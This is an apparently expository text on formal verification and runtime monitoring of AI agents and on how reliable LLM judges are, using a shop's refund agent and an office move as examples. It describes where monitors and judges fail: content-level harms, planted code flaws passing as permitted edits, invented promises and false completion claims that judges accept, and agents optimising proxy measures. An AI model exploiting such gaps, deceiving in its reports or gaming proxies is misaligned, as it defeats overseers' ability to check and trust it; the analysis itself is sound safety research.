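Engineers can also break a correct program on purpose and check that the specification rejects it. If they remove the line that subtracts earlier refunds, the second refund rule catches the fault and the first does not. But a specification that rejects every program would also pass this test, so engineers have to try it on a correct program too. Cornish and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their test of translators. A program that turned every true statement into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score while discarding the meaning of both. Planted faults also may not resemble the mistakes people really make.

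A proof of a general property covers cases that nobody listed. The shop might require that total refunds on an order never exceed the amount paid. This can't be proved from the first rule, and a solver can return the two 50-dollar refunds as a counterexample. Sankar and colleagues proved a general property of their DTap policies: every call the guard admits uses a reviewed tool, has permission for each of its effects and, if it needs approval, comes with an unused confirmation. A policy that refuses everything would also satisfy the shop's property, as with Eisele's stock rule. The shop therefore needs a second property, for example that a customer with an eligible order and no earlier refund can get a full refund. Eisele warns that if one agent writes the code, the model and the theorem, all three can contain the same misunderstanding.

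An independent second translation may expose that misunderstanding. *NeuroSTAR* has several models translate the same sentence, computes where their formulas differ in meaning, and uses the differences to guide the models towards a single formula. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered datasets. For the refund policy, it might be better to stop at the disagreement and ask the shop's manager about the two 50-dollar refunds, since she can answer without reading logic. But if both translators make the same mistake, they won't disagree, and Zhang and colleagues note that different language models tend to make related errors. Software also can't always determine whether two translations agree. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a limited search for proofs left 70 of 183 pairs undecided.

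Sometimes the written policy is the problem. Before testing their system, NeuroSTAR's developers removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because it was ambiguous or inconsistent. *PolicyBank* (2026) reports that audits of *τ-bench* found reference answers that contradicted the benchmark's own policy documents. In one example, the reference agent cancels insured flights for reasons other than health or weather. Under a faithful translation of the policy, those cancellations would be violations. Only the people who wrote the policy can decide whether to change the reference answer or the rule.

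## Where do formal methods stop in open-ended work?

Suppose the shop's owners now ask the agent to plan the company's move to a new office. Parts of this job are as easy to specify as a refund, but four obstacles stand in the way of proving that the agent will do all of it well. First, some questions about programs can't be answered by any general method. Second, some harm depends on what a message means. Third, a proof relies on a description of the world, which may be wrong. Fourth, the language model behind the agent is far too large to check exhaustively.

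### What no checker can decide

Nobody can build a checker that correctly determines, for every script, whether it would ever delete the customer list. For any program P, we can write a script that runs P in a sealed area, where it can't touch the list, and then deletes the list. This script deletes the list if and only if P stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which no program can do.

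In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a property such as "always computes the right refund." Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends on what a program computes and not on how its code is written.

The theorem rules out only a checker that works automatically on every program and always gives the right answer. Engineers can get around it by giving up one of those demands:

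- They can prove one program correct at a time, as LeanGuard's developers did with its decision procedure.
- They can restrict the language, as Cedar's designers did by banning general loops.
- They can accept false alarms. Sistla and colleagues explain that no general method can reconstruct exactly how data moved from system calls alone, so Tether overestimates the movement.
- They can refuse any program that comes without a proof.

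When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most of the runs a monitor stops are harmless. Tether stopped 4.7% of the harmless runs in its tests. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor with that false alarm rate stops about 47 harmless runs for every attack it catches. A person who has to review all 48 may soon stop reading them carefully.

### What a monitor can enforce

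"Never refund more than the customer paid" is a safety property, a requirement that nothing bad happens. "Every eligible customer eventually gets her refund" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. They differ in when a violation becomes final:

- If a run breaks a safety property, some finite beginning of the run already has no acceptable continuation. Once 100 dollars have gone out on an 80-dollar order, nothing that follows can make the run acceptable.
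- Under a liveness property, every finite beginning has an acceptable continuation. However long the customer has waited, the refund could still come tomorrow.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a run and halt it. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result as showing that only safety properties qualify. The monitor has to decide from what has happened so far, so it can't enforce a rule that the customer must eventually be paid. It has no grounds to halt the agent while payment is still possible, and halting the agent wouldn't make the payment.

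A deadline turns this liveness property into a safety property, because a refund due within 14 days is late if it hasn't been issued by the start of day 15. Basin and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from events, such as the passing of time, that it can only observe. The shop's monitor can therefore block an excessive refund but can only warn someone about a late one.

Formal methods also cannot fully enforce rules that compare several runs of an agent. Suppose a shop's refund agent must not reveal that an account is under investigation for fraud. It pays most customers at once but tells those under investigation that their refund will take a few days. Neither reply reveals the investigation by itself, but a customer who knows how the shop treats others can infer it. Computer scientists call such a rule a hyperproperty because it applies to a set of runs. Sistla and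 colleagues acknowledge that Tether cannot enforce liveness properties or precisely guarantee hyperproperties.

A monitor that can delay or insert actions can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the agent. Suppose every refund must come with a confirmation email. If the monitor can only halt, stopping the agent after the refund guarantees that the email never goes out. If it can hold actions back, it can delay the refund until the agent has written the email and then release both. It could also insert a standard email itself. Tether has a similar power over files because its sandbox lets it examine all of a command's changes before any take effect.

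These methods work only when there is something suitable to release or insert. If the agent never produces a plan for the office move, the monitor can't supply one. A sandbox also can't show how a customer will react to a message before she receives it.

### Harm in the words

A reply to a customer can do damage without changing any record. LeanGuard doesn't check replies, so customer-service and travel attacks that needed only a harmful reply still succeeded in 30.2% of the runs it guarded.

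In medical tests by Sankar and colleagues, five categories of direct attack, including manipulating a diagnosis and ignoring a patient's allergies, still succeeded 21.4% to 37.0% of the time. An agent can harm a patient who is allergic to penicillin by recommending the drug, even if it calls no tools.

The same problem arises when an agent edits code. If the agent has permission to change a file, Tether can't distinguish a repair from a deliberately planted flaw, because both are permitted writes. Sistla and colleagues examined the replayable runs that fell outside Tether's scope. In 28.2% of these runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other, a monitor would have had to interpret the content. They conclude that no formal runtime monitor can handle such cases.

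Other runs were out of scope because they used background processes or databases. Tether intercepted another 36.3% and 71.5% of runs when a rule banned both, but a shop's agent needs a database to do its job.

Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a trusted language model to classify what an edit does. Tether's guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

Parts of a message can be specified. For example, a program can require every dollar amount in a reply to match the order record. But suppose the agent tells a customer on day 29 that she has 30 days to return her order, and the shop is closed the next day. The agent's reply is accurate but still misleads her.

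Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, propose translating a conversation into logic and checking it for contradictions. They combine three sets of statements: the rules of the dialogue (Σ_P), the claims made in it (Σ_D) and the properties it should have (Σ_V). The conversation passes if

Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥

which means that no contradiction follows from the three sets together. An agent would fail if it said that every order is refundable for 30 days, that the customer's order arrived ten days ago, and that it is not refundable. But an agent that is consistently wrong would pass unless someone had included the true facts among the statements. Nieves and colleagues also list reliable translation from real conversation into logic as an open challenge, so for now this is a proposal and not a working safeguard.

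### A proof about a model

Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about the value of program proofs long before language models existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, explain it, simplify it and use it. They argued that program proofs don't get this scrutiny because they are so long and dull that nobody reads them.

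Proof checkers address much of this objection. A kernel such as Lean's applies the same rules to the millionth step as to the first, so people can concentrate on checking the kernel and the theorem statement. They still have to check these themselves, because a kernel can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving.

Brian Cantwell Smith raised a different problem in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He argued that a program acts on the world through a model of it, and every model leaves something out. A proof covers only the relationship between the program and the model, so it cannot show that the model fits the world. In October 1960, for example, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. If the designers never thought of the moon, they could have proved that the software met its specification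 and still received the false alarm.

James Fetzer made a related point in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof is about an abstract program, while a running program is a physical process on a machine that may overheat or have a faulty chip. Only experience can show that the machine behaves as the proof assumes. Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter that he had misrepresented the purpose of program verification. A civil engineer also calculates with a model of a bridge, and the calculation is useful even though the steel might be defective.

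Both sides can find support in a 2011 experiment. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr fed randomly generated programs to compilers, which translate code into processor instructions. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof covering some of its parts. They found no wrong translations in those parts, although other compilers had many bugs in the equivalent parts. The faults they found in CompCert came from parts without a proof and from an incomplete description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. The proof had removed a whole class of bugs, but the remaining faults were the kind Smith and Fetzer had described.

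### Checking the agent itself

The proofs described so far concern software around the language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, verified the model's own decisions, in environments small enough to enumerate. Their method has four steps:

1. An engineer describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every result.
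2. Software turns the current state into a prompt, asks the language model what to do, and reads an action from its answer.
3. The software adds the states that this action could lead to, then repeats the second step for each new state until there are none left.
4. A program called a model checker calculates the exact probability that something bad will happen.

If I is the function that writes the prompt, f the language model and O the function that reads its answer, the action in state s is

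π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

In one test, the agent has to cross a frozen lake of 16 squares to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. It moves in the direction it chooses only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five small open models had a 0.96 to 0.98 probability of falling in, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained for the task.

The fifth model, Mistral 7B, had exactly zero probability of falling in. The proof that it satisfies the safety property is correct, but the model can never complete the task, because it can reach only four states and the shortest route from the start to the frisbee crosses seven squares.

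Even these tiny environments took a long time to check. With one model that reasoned at length before answering, the check took more than four hours to cover 17 states of the frozen lake and timed out after five hours on a simplified stock market. The largest completed check of a language model covered 691 states.

Gross and colleagues also made two assumptions that a customer-service agent doesn't meet. They fixed the random seed, so the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, and they assumed that each decision depended only on the current state. A service agent's next step can depend on the whole conversation. Models read text as tokens, or word fragments, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 tokens. An engineer could group similar messages, but would then have to prove that the agent treats every message in a group alike.

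Testing is more practical but gives a weaker result. If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure, on the same mix of requests it will receive in use.

### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to use proofs for much more than safeguarding refunds. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that even a superintelligent attacker cannot do what is mathematically impossible. People could therefore use a powerful AI without trusting it. They could ask it for a design and a proof that the design is safe, then check the proof with a small program they do trust. The paper's proposals include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers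 that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in approved places.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals a common form with three components: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks an AI system's outputs against both. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

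Nora Ammann, one of those authors, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that tests alone can't provide a rigorous guarantee because testers can't try every input. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, but with this one, they are written down where outsiders can examine them. The same model and specification can also be used for many AI systems, which spreads the work of producing them.

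The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this work since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work under mathematical guarantees in critical industries, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such a gatekeeper. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

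The programme has also moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. It had been about to choose a team to develop the necessary AI capabilities, but its leaders now expected many of these to arrive without their help (ARIA, 2025). The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. As a precedent, Ammann cites an earlier American project in which formally verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

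### What the critics say

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that nobody has a proof of this kind for any machine in the physical world. Engineers verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof covered bugs in the code, not whether the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

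The problem is worse in biology. In 2022, a leading simulation modeled 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell with two billion atoms. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years, starting from measurements that nobody can make.

A reader commented under the essay that this argument is aimed at a proposal nobody made. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a synthesiser that refuses to make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. This is a good reply for listed pathogens, but it doesn't help with a dangerous sequence that nobody has seen before.

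Ammann responds to the measurement problem by arguing that a model can be imprecise and still be right. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This is called a sound over-approximation, because it covers everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. If the system is safe in every case the model covers, nobody needs the exact temperature. Ammann also proposes a runtime monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a more cautious system when they differ.

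Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can contain probabilities, so supporters could instead promise that the risk stays below a stated limit.

A critic in the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the idea that sound models could be precise enough to be useful "risible". The comments also include the question of how anyone would construct a sound model of human psychology, and the supporters have no good answer. Physics and measurement can give a range for a temperature, but a range that safely covers everything a person might do after reading a message would be so wide that it would prove almost nothing. The approach therefore looks promising for power grids and software, but weak for systems whose main effect is on people.

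In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to develop formally verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. One of his reasons is that developers who built only verified tools instead of generally capable AI could not compete.

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can check that a proof about a DNA synthesiser is valid, but can't easily check that it describes the synthesiser on her bench, which could have hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. A customer of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann's 2026 plan for the UK programme also treats this as an open problem.

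### What changes when proofs are cheap

In 2024, the labour of writing proofs was a serious objection to using formal methods. That objection has weakened more than any other, because AI can now write machine-checked proofs that run to millions of lines, which no team would have attempted by hand. An agent that writes a script can often write a proof for it too, so requiring a proof with every program is now a practical way around Rice's theorem.

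Nobody will read a proof of that length, so the scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted now matters most for the specification, which is shorter. Ammann expects the same shift in the UK programme. As proofs multiply, he expects trust to depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

Dickson predicted that AI would greatly help these projects only once it was superintelligent, if at all. He accepted that it would improve theorem proving, but his doubts were about modelling and measurement. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't resolve those doubts. AI can propose a model of a building or search for cases that a specification omits, but someone still has to check whether the lift works. The problems of Smith's moon and Fetzer's faulty chip also remain unsolved.

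AI has made part of verifying the language model easier, because it can write the proof. But the proof still requires a precise statement of what the model should do with every possible message, and a misleading reply is no easier to define than before.

### Planning an office move

The move to a new office runs into most of these limits. Suppose the shop gets the keys on June 1 and must leave its old office by June 30. The internet provider needs 10 to 24 days after June 1 to connect the building. Staff can move only on a Saturday, after the connection is working.

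If m is the day in June on which they move and τ is the number of days the provider takes, a safe date satisfies

for every τ from 10 to 24: 1 + τ ≤ m ≤ 30

The Saturdays in June 2027 are the 5th, 12th, 19th and 26th. The 12th works only if the provider is quick, and the 19th fails if the connection takes longer than 18 days. The 26th works for every delay in the range, so a program can prove it is safe.

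The proof depends on the range of delays the agent assumes. If the agent allowed for a delay of any length, no date would pass, which is a small example of the over-approximation critics complain about. If the provider takes 40 days, which is outside the range, the proof no longer applies. The company can prepare for this by negotiating an option to stay in the old office for another month. The specification can then require that the option remain open until at least June 25, the last day the connection should arrive. A monitor can check the line that day and, if it is dead, alert someone to use the option.

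Ammann's 2026 plan lists construction scheduling among the possible applications of verified AI, and the timetable is the part of the move that suits it best. The rest varies:

| Part of the move | Can someone specify it? | What a program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Yes | The dates work for every delay in the stated range | Whether the range is right |
| Payments | Yes | Each one goes to an approved supplier and the total stays within budget | Whether a quote leaves something out |
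| Desks | Yes | Everyone has one, and the plan shows step-free access where needed | Whether the floor plan matches the building |
| Choice of movers | Partly | Price, insurance and available dates | Whether the crew is careful |
| Seating teams together | Partly | The distance between colleagues' desks | Whether they will work better there |
| Messages to staff | Partly | Dates and addresses match the plan | Whether people will misunderstand or resent them |
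| Little disruption | Only through a substitute, such as hours offline | The substitute | What the staff find disruptive |
| Choice of office | Only its measurable requirements | Rent, size and travel times | Whether the company will be glad of it in five years |

Measures that stand in for a goal need the most care, because the agent may optimize for them instead of the goal. If the specification measures disruption only in hours offline, the agent can meet it by keeping the network running all weekend, even if staff can't find their keyboards on Monday.

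## How reliable is one language model as the judge of another?

No program can check some parts of the office move, such as whether staff will understand a message. People can judge these parts, but their time is expensive. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label each step in recordings of agents doing 305 computer tasks. The labelling took more than 5,000 hours. Their most expensive LLM judge labelled the same recordings for about 250 dollars.

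### How a judge is built

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, defines an LLM judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the work to be judged, C is the context that the judge receives along with it, and ŷ is the verdict. To judge a refund conversation, the shop would have to settle four things:

- The instructions, such as "decide whether the agent followed the refund policy".
- The rubric, with items such as an identity check before the payment.
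- The evidence, which may be only the agent's last message, the whole trace, or access to the order records.
- The form of the verdict, such as "pass" or "fail" with a reason. Many judges instead compare two answers and pick the better one.

The practice of using one language model to judge another spread after the release of MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, in 2023. GPT-4's verdicts on the answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, according to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The MT-Bench paper also described three biases that people still test for: judges favoured answers based on their position, their length, and whether the judge itself had written them.

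A high rate of agreement can mean very little. Suppose a person reviews the shop's conversations and finds that the agent handled 90% of them well. A judge that passes every conversation agrees with her 90% of the time without finding a single mistake. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of conversations on which the person and the judge agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each of them gives a "pass". For the judge that passes everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.9, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1.

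Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people on 85% of comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between these figures, because the 85% leaves out comparisons that people scored as ties. The other 20 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.49, so MT-Bench hardly separates a small open model from Claude Opus 4.6.

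The labels in JudgeBench depend on which answer is correct, not on which one people prefer. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.31 on this benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.88. Recent models are much better than older ones at recognising a correct answer, but only slightly better at predicting which answer people will prefer. People also disagree with one another about which answer is better, which limits how well any judge can predict their preferences.

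### Order, length and authorship

To test for position bias, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, showed judges the same two answers in both orders. They measured the share of verdicts that changed with the order, then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend outside judging, with less bias in larger models and in those that reason before they answer.

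The bias is still large in some settings. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had judges choose the better of two summaries, with no option to call them equal. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. In *BayesJudge* (2026), also on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second summary in 794 of them and the first in one. But in Norman and colleagues' chat test, the same model picked one position only about 4 percentage points more often than an even split. The size of the bias evidently depends on the task as well as the model, possibly because two summaries of the same text are often about equally good, so the order can affect the choice more.

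A developer can detect position bias by asking for each verdict with the answers in both orders and accepting a winner only if the two verdicts agree. Repeating the same prompt won't reveal the bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time but had the strongest position biases of all 21 judges.

A judge's consistency may also depend on the language. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small Qwen model by showing it each pair of answers in both orders. The model gave the same verdict both times for 63% of English pairs and 48% of Swahili pairs. The test used only ten reference answers per language, so it justifies little more than checking whether other judges show the same gap.

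Length has become less of a problem for judges of text. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Lukassen and colleagues found the opposite bias in all five 2026 judges, which became more likely to reject the better of two answers when it was padded. Length still seems to be a problem for judges that look at images as well as text. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them more vulnerable to length than to order, and some strongly preferred the wordier answer.

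Tone still affects the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions, one clearer than the other. The 2026 judges picked the clearer answer 94–98% of the time. After GPT-4 Turbo padded one of the answers or rewrote it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the average fell to 77–84%. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so tone and padding may not account for the whole drop.

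Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that gives its own answers higher marks may have written better answers. This problem runs through the research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). On hard questions, a model that got the answer wrong may also misjudge other models' wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as self-preference only the difference between how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer and how often it prefers a similarly wrong answer from another model of about the same ability.

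In the mobile-agent study, Wang, Gu and colleagues made a comparable correction and found no sign that judges are more lenient toward models from their own family. The Qwen judge accepted failed runs by Qwen models 8.8 percentage points less often than expected, and GPT-5 mini showed no clear difference.

### What the judge reads and what it is told to check

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how well judges find a mistake in a single refund, which is a different task from comparing two answers. The test used a simulated support desk with a procedure much like the shop's. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, either refund the authorised amount or pass the case to a person, and then reply.

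A fixed script handles each request correctly. A program then introduces one fault into the correct run, such as leaving out the eligibility check, and replays it. Each faulty run therefore differs from a correct run by one known fault, so nobody has to label the runs by hand. The test set contains 400 runs, 100 correct and 50 with each of six kinds of fault.

Four of the six kinds of fault leave the agent's reply to the customer unchanged: fetching the wrong information, looking up a product that doesn't exist, skipping the eligibility check, and refunding the wrong amount. In the other two, the agent stops early or adds an invented promise to its reply.

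Mohammadi used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, as two judges. One read only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and judged the reply. The other read the whole trace and was told to check each step.

| Fault | Reply-only judge flagged | Reply-only judge flagged the clean originals | Step-checking judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds that leave the reply unchanged | 34–76%, depending on the kind | Equally often | 100% |
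| Agent stops early | 100% | 34% | 96% |
| Agent adds an invented promise | 50% | 34% | 18% |

The share of faulty runs that a judge flags is its recall. Going by recall alone, the reply-only judge seems to catch up to three quarters of the hidden faults. In fact it could not have detected any of them, because it received exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the original. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting one rate from the other:

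Δ = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on their clean originals

Δ is zero for all four hidden faults. The judge tended to flag refunds whether or not anything was wrong with them. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of 50 clean runs in which the agent had correctly passed the case to a person. Recall was highest for the faults that occur only in refunds.

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Both the extra evidence and the instruction contributed. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but told it to flag a run only if the reply gave a reason, Δ for the hidden faults was 0.69 instead of 1.

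The same judge did badly on invented promises. In one run, the agent finished by telling the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the trace. The judge went through all six steps, found that each followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented sentences tested, the judge caught one, an apology with a voucher, in all eight runs, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it. An agent's own account of its work can also sway a judge, and Mohammadi cites Advani's finding that LLM judges struggle to catch false claims of completion.

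These numbers come from small models and an artificial setting. Another model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Frontier models might check replies much more carefully, but Mohammadi didn't test any. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. The step-checking judge flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the same round of tests, a language model handled 60 requests itself, and a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped early. The judge flagged only six of them.

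### Judges that can look for themselves

A trace may not contain the evidence a judge needs. In Flynt's GroundEval example, judges that could not open a wiki gave high marks to a false answer about one of its pages. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges do better when they can look for evidence themselves. It has 155 tasks involving web searches, files and databases, and office software, with 516 labelled runs. For tasks that change files, a database or a desktop, the benchmark replays the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge can then inspect with tools.

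AJ-Bench scores judges by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of the runs the judge accepts that really succeeded. Recall, R, is here the share of successful runs that the judge accepts, whereas in Mohammadi's test it was the share of faulty runs flagged. The formula is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeeded, and a judge accepts 50 runs, 40 of which succeeded. Its precision is 40/50 = 0.80, its recall is 40/60 = 0.67, and its F1 is 0.73. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a judge needs both to be high to get a high F1.

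Giving the judge access to the environment raised F1 by 0.13 for both models that Shi and colleagues tested this way, from 0.59 to an average of 0.72 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gain for GPT-5 mini was largest on presentations (0.31) and smallest on databases (0.02), probably because a list of database commands already shows most of what changed, while a list of mouse clicks doesn't show the finished slide. Letting the judge take more turns to investigate also helped. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and GPT-5 mini scored 0.76 at medium effort and 0.74 at high.

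An F1 of 0.72 is modest. If half the runs in a set succeeded, a judge that accepted every run would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. AJ-Bench is probably close to that balance on its file, database and office tasks. A stronger model can make up for a lack of tools, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without any. All the models tested date from 2025, so current ones may well do better, with or without tools.

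Phone agents pose the same problem of missing evidence. Wang, Gu and colleagues had people label 931 runs across 59 Android apps, then compared the labels with the verdicts of 30 judges, which combined six judging methods with five models. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash, given the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots, was the best judge and one of the simplest. Two human annotators agreed on 88% of runs before discussing their differences, so a score of 91% leaves little room for improvement on these labels.

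Some changes never appear on the screen. If an app saves a setting without showing a confirmation, a judge that has only screenshots may conclude that the agent did nothing. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined 48 runs that GPT-5 mini misjudged under at least four of the five existing methods. In seven, the judges missed a change that the screenshots didn't show. In another 12, the judges relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier.

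Different models made opposite mistakes. GPT-5 mini rejected successful runs in 30 of its 48 persistent errors, while Qwen2.5-VL accepted failed runs in 71 of its 78. Changing the judge could move an agent by up to 13 places in a ranking.

Judges have a more detailed job in OSWorld-Pro, where they answer four questions about every step. Each task consists of about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers, multiplied by 100. The judge is GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort.

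| Question about each step | People | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress towards it? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete it? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was almost as good as people at recognising a completed subgoal, but much worse at recognising an impossible one, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. It missed more impossible subgoals when it reasoned more. People marked subgoals as impossible in 15.3% of cases, while the judge did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that whether a subgoal is possible is partly subjective, because an option may seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu. Two people labelled each task independently, and they also disagreed more about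 feasibility than about completion, though far less than the judge disagreed with them.

### Why most of a judge's flags can be wrong

Mohammadi's test set contains three faulty runs for every clean one. A shop's real conversations would contain far fewer faults, so false alarms could outnumber correct flags, as with Tether and rare attacks. Over all six kinds of fault, the reply-only judge had a recall of 61%, and it raised false alarms on 33% of clean runs. Suppose that 5% of the shop's conversations contain a fault. Out of 1,000 conversations, we would expect roughly these numbers:

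| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| Correct | 314 | 636 | 950 |
| Total | 345 | 655 | 1,000 |

Only 31 of the 345 flags are right, or about 9%. On average, a reviewer has to read 11 flagged conversations to find one fault, compared with 20 conversations picked at random.

In general, if π is the share of runs that are faulty, R is the judge's recall for faults and F is its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

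πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, only about 55% of its flags would be right. Someone would have to test a judge on many more clean runs to show that it is good enough for the shop.

#### Correcting the count

A judge with many false alarms can still be useful for estimating how often the agent fails, provided that its error rates are known. Like a faulty checker's average reward, the share of runs it flags, q, mixes right and wrong verdicts:

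q = πR + (1 − π)F

Solving for the true failure rate gives

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

If the judge flags 38% of this month's conversations, the uncorrected estimate of the agent's failure rate is 38%, and the corrected estimate is (0.38 − 0.33) / (0.61 − 0.33), or about 18%.

The correction works badly when R and F are close together, because it divides by the difference between them, and a small divisor magnifies any error in either rate. In Mohammadi's data, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 24% to 43%. The same calculation gives a failure rate of 38% at the low end of that interval and an impossible negative rate at the high end. For a judge with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimate would be 39%, and an error of three percentage points in the false-alarm rate would change it by only about two points.

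Statisticians call the difference R − F Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) uses it to argue that developers should choose judges by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty runs and its accuracy on clean runs. The mobile-agent results support this, since balanced accuracy was the best of five measures of judge quality at predicting how closely a judge's estimates matched the agents' true success rates.

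The judge's error rates must also be measured on the same kind of work it will assess. If a judge flags 13 of 17 clean refunds and none of 50 clean referrals, its average false-alarm rate depends on the mix of requests. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let them differ between groups of cases.

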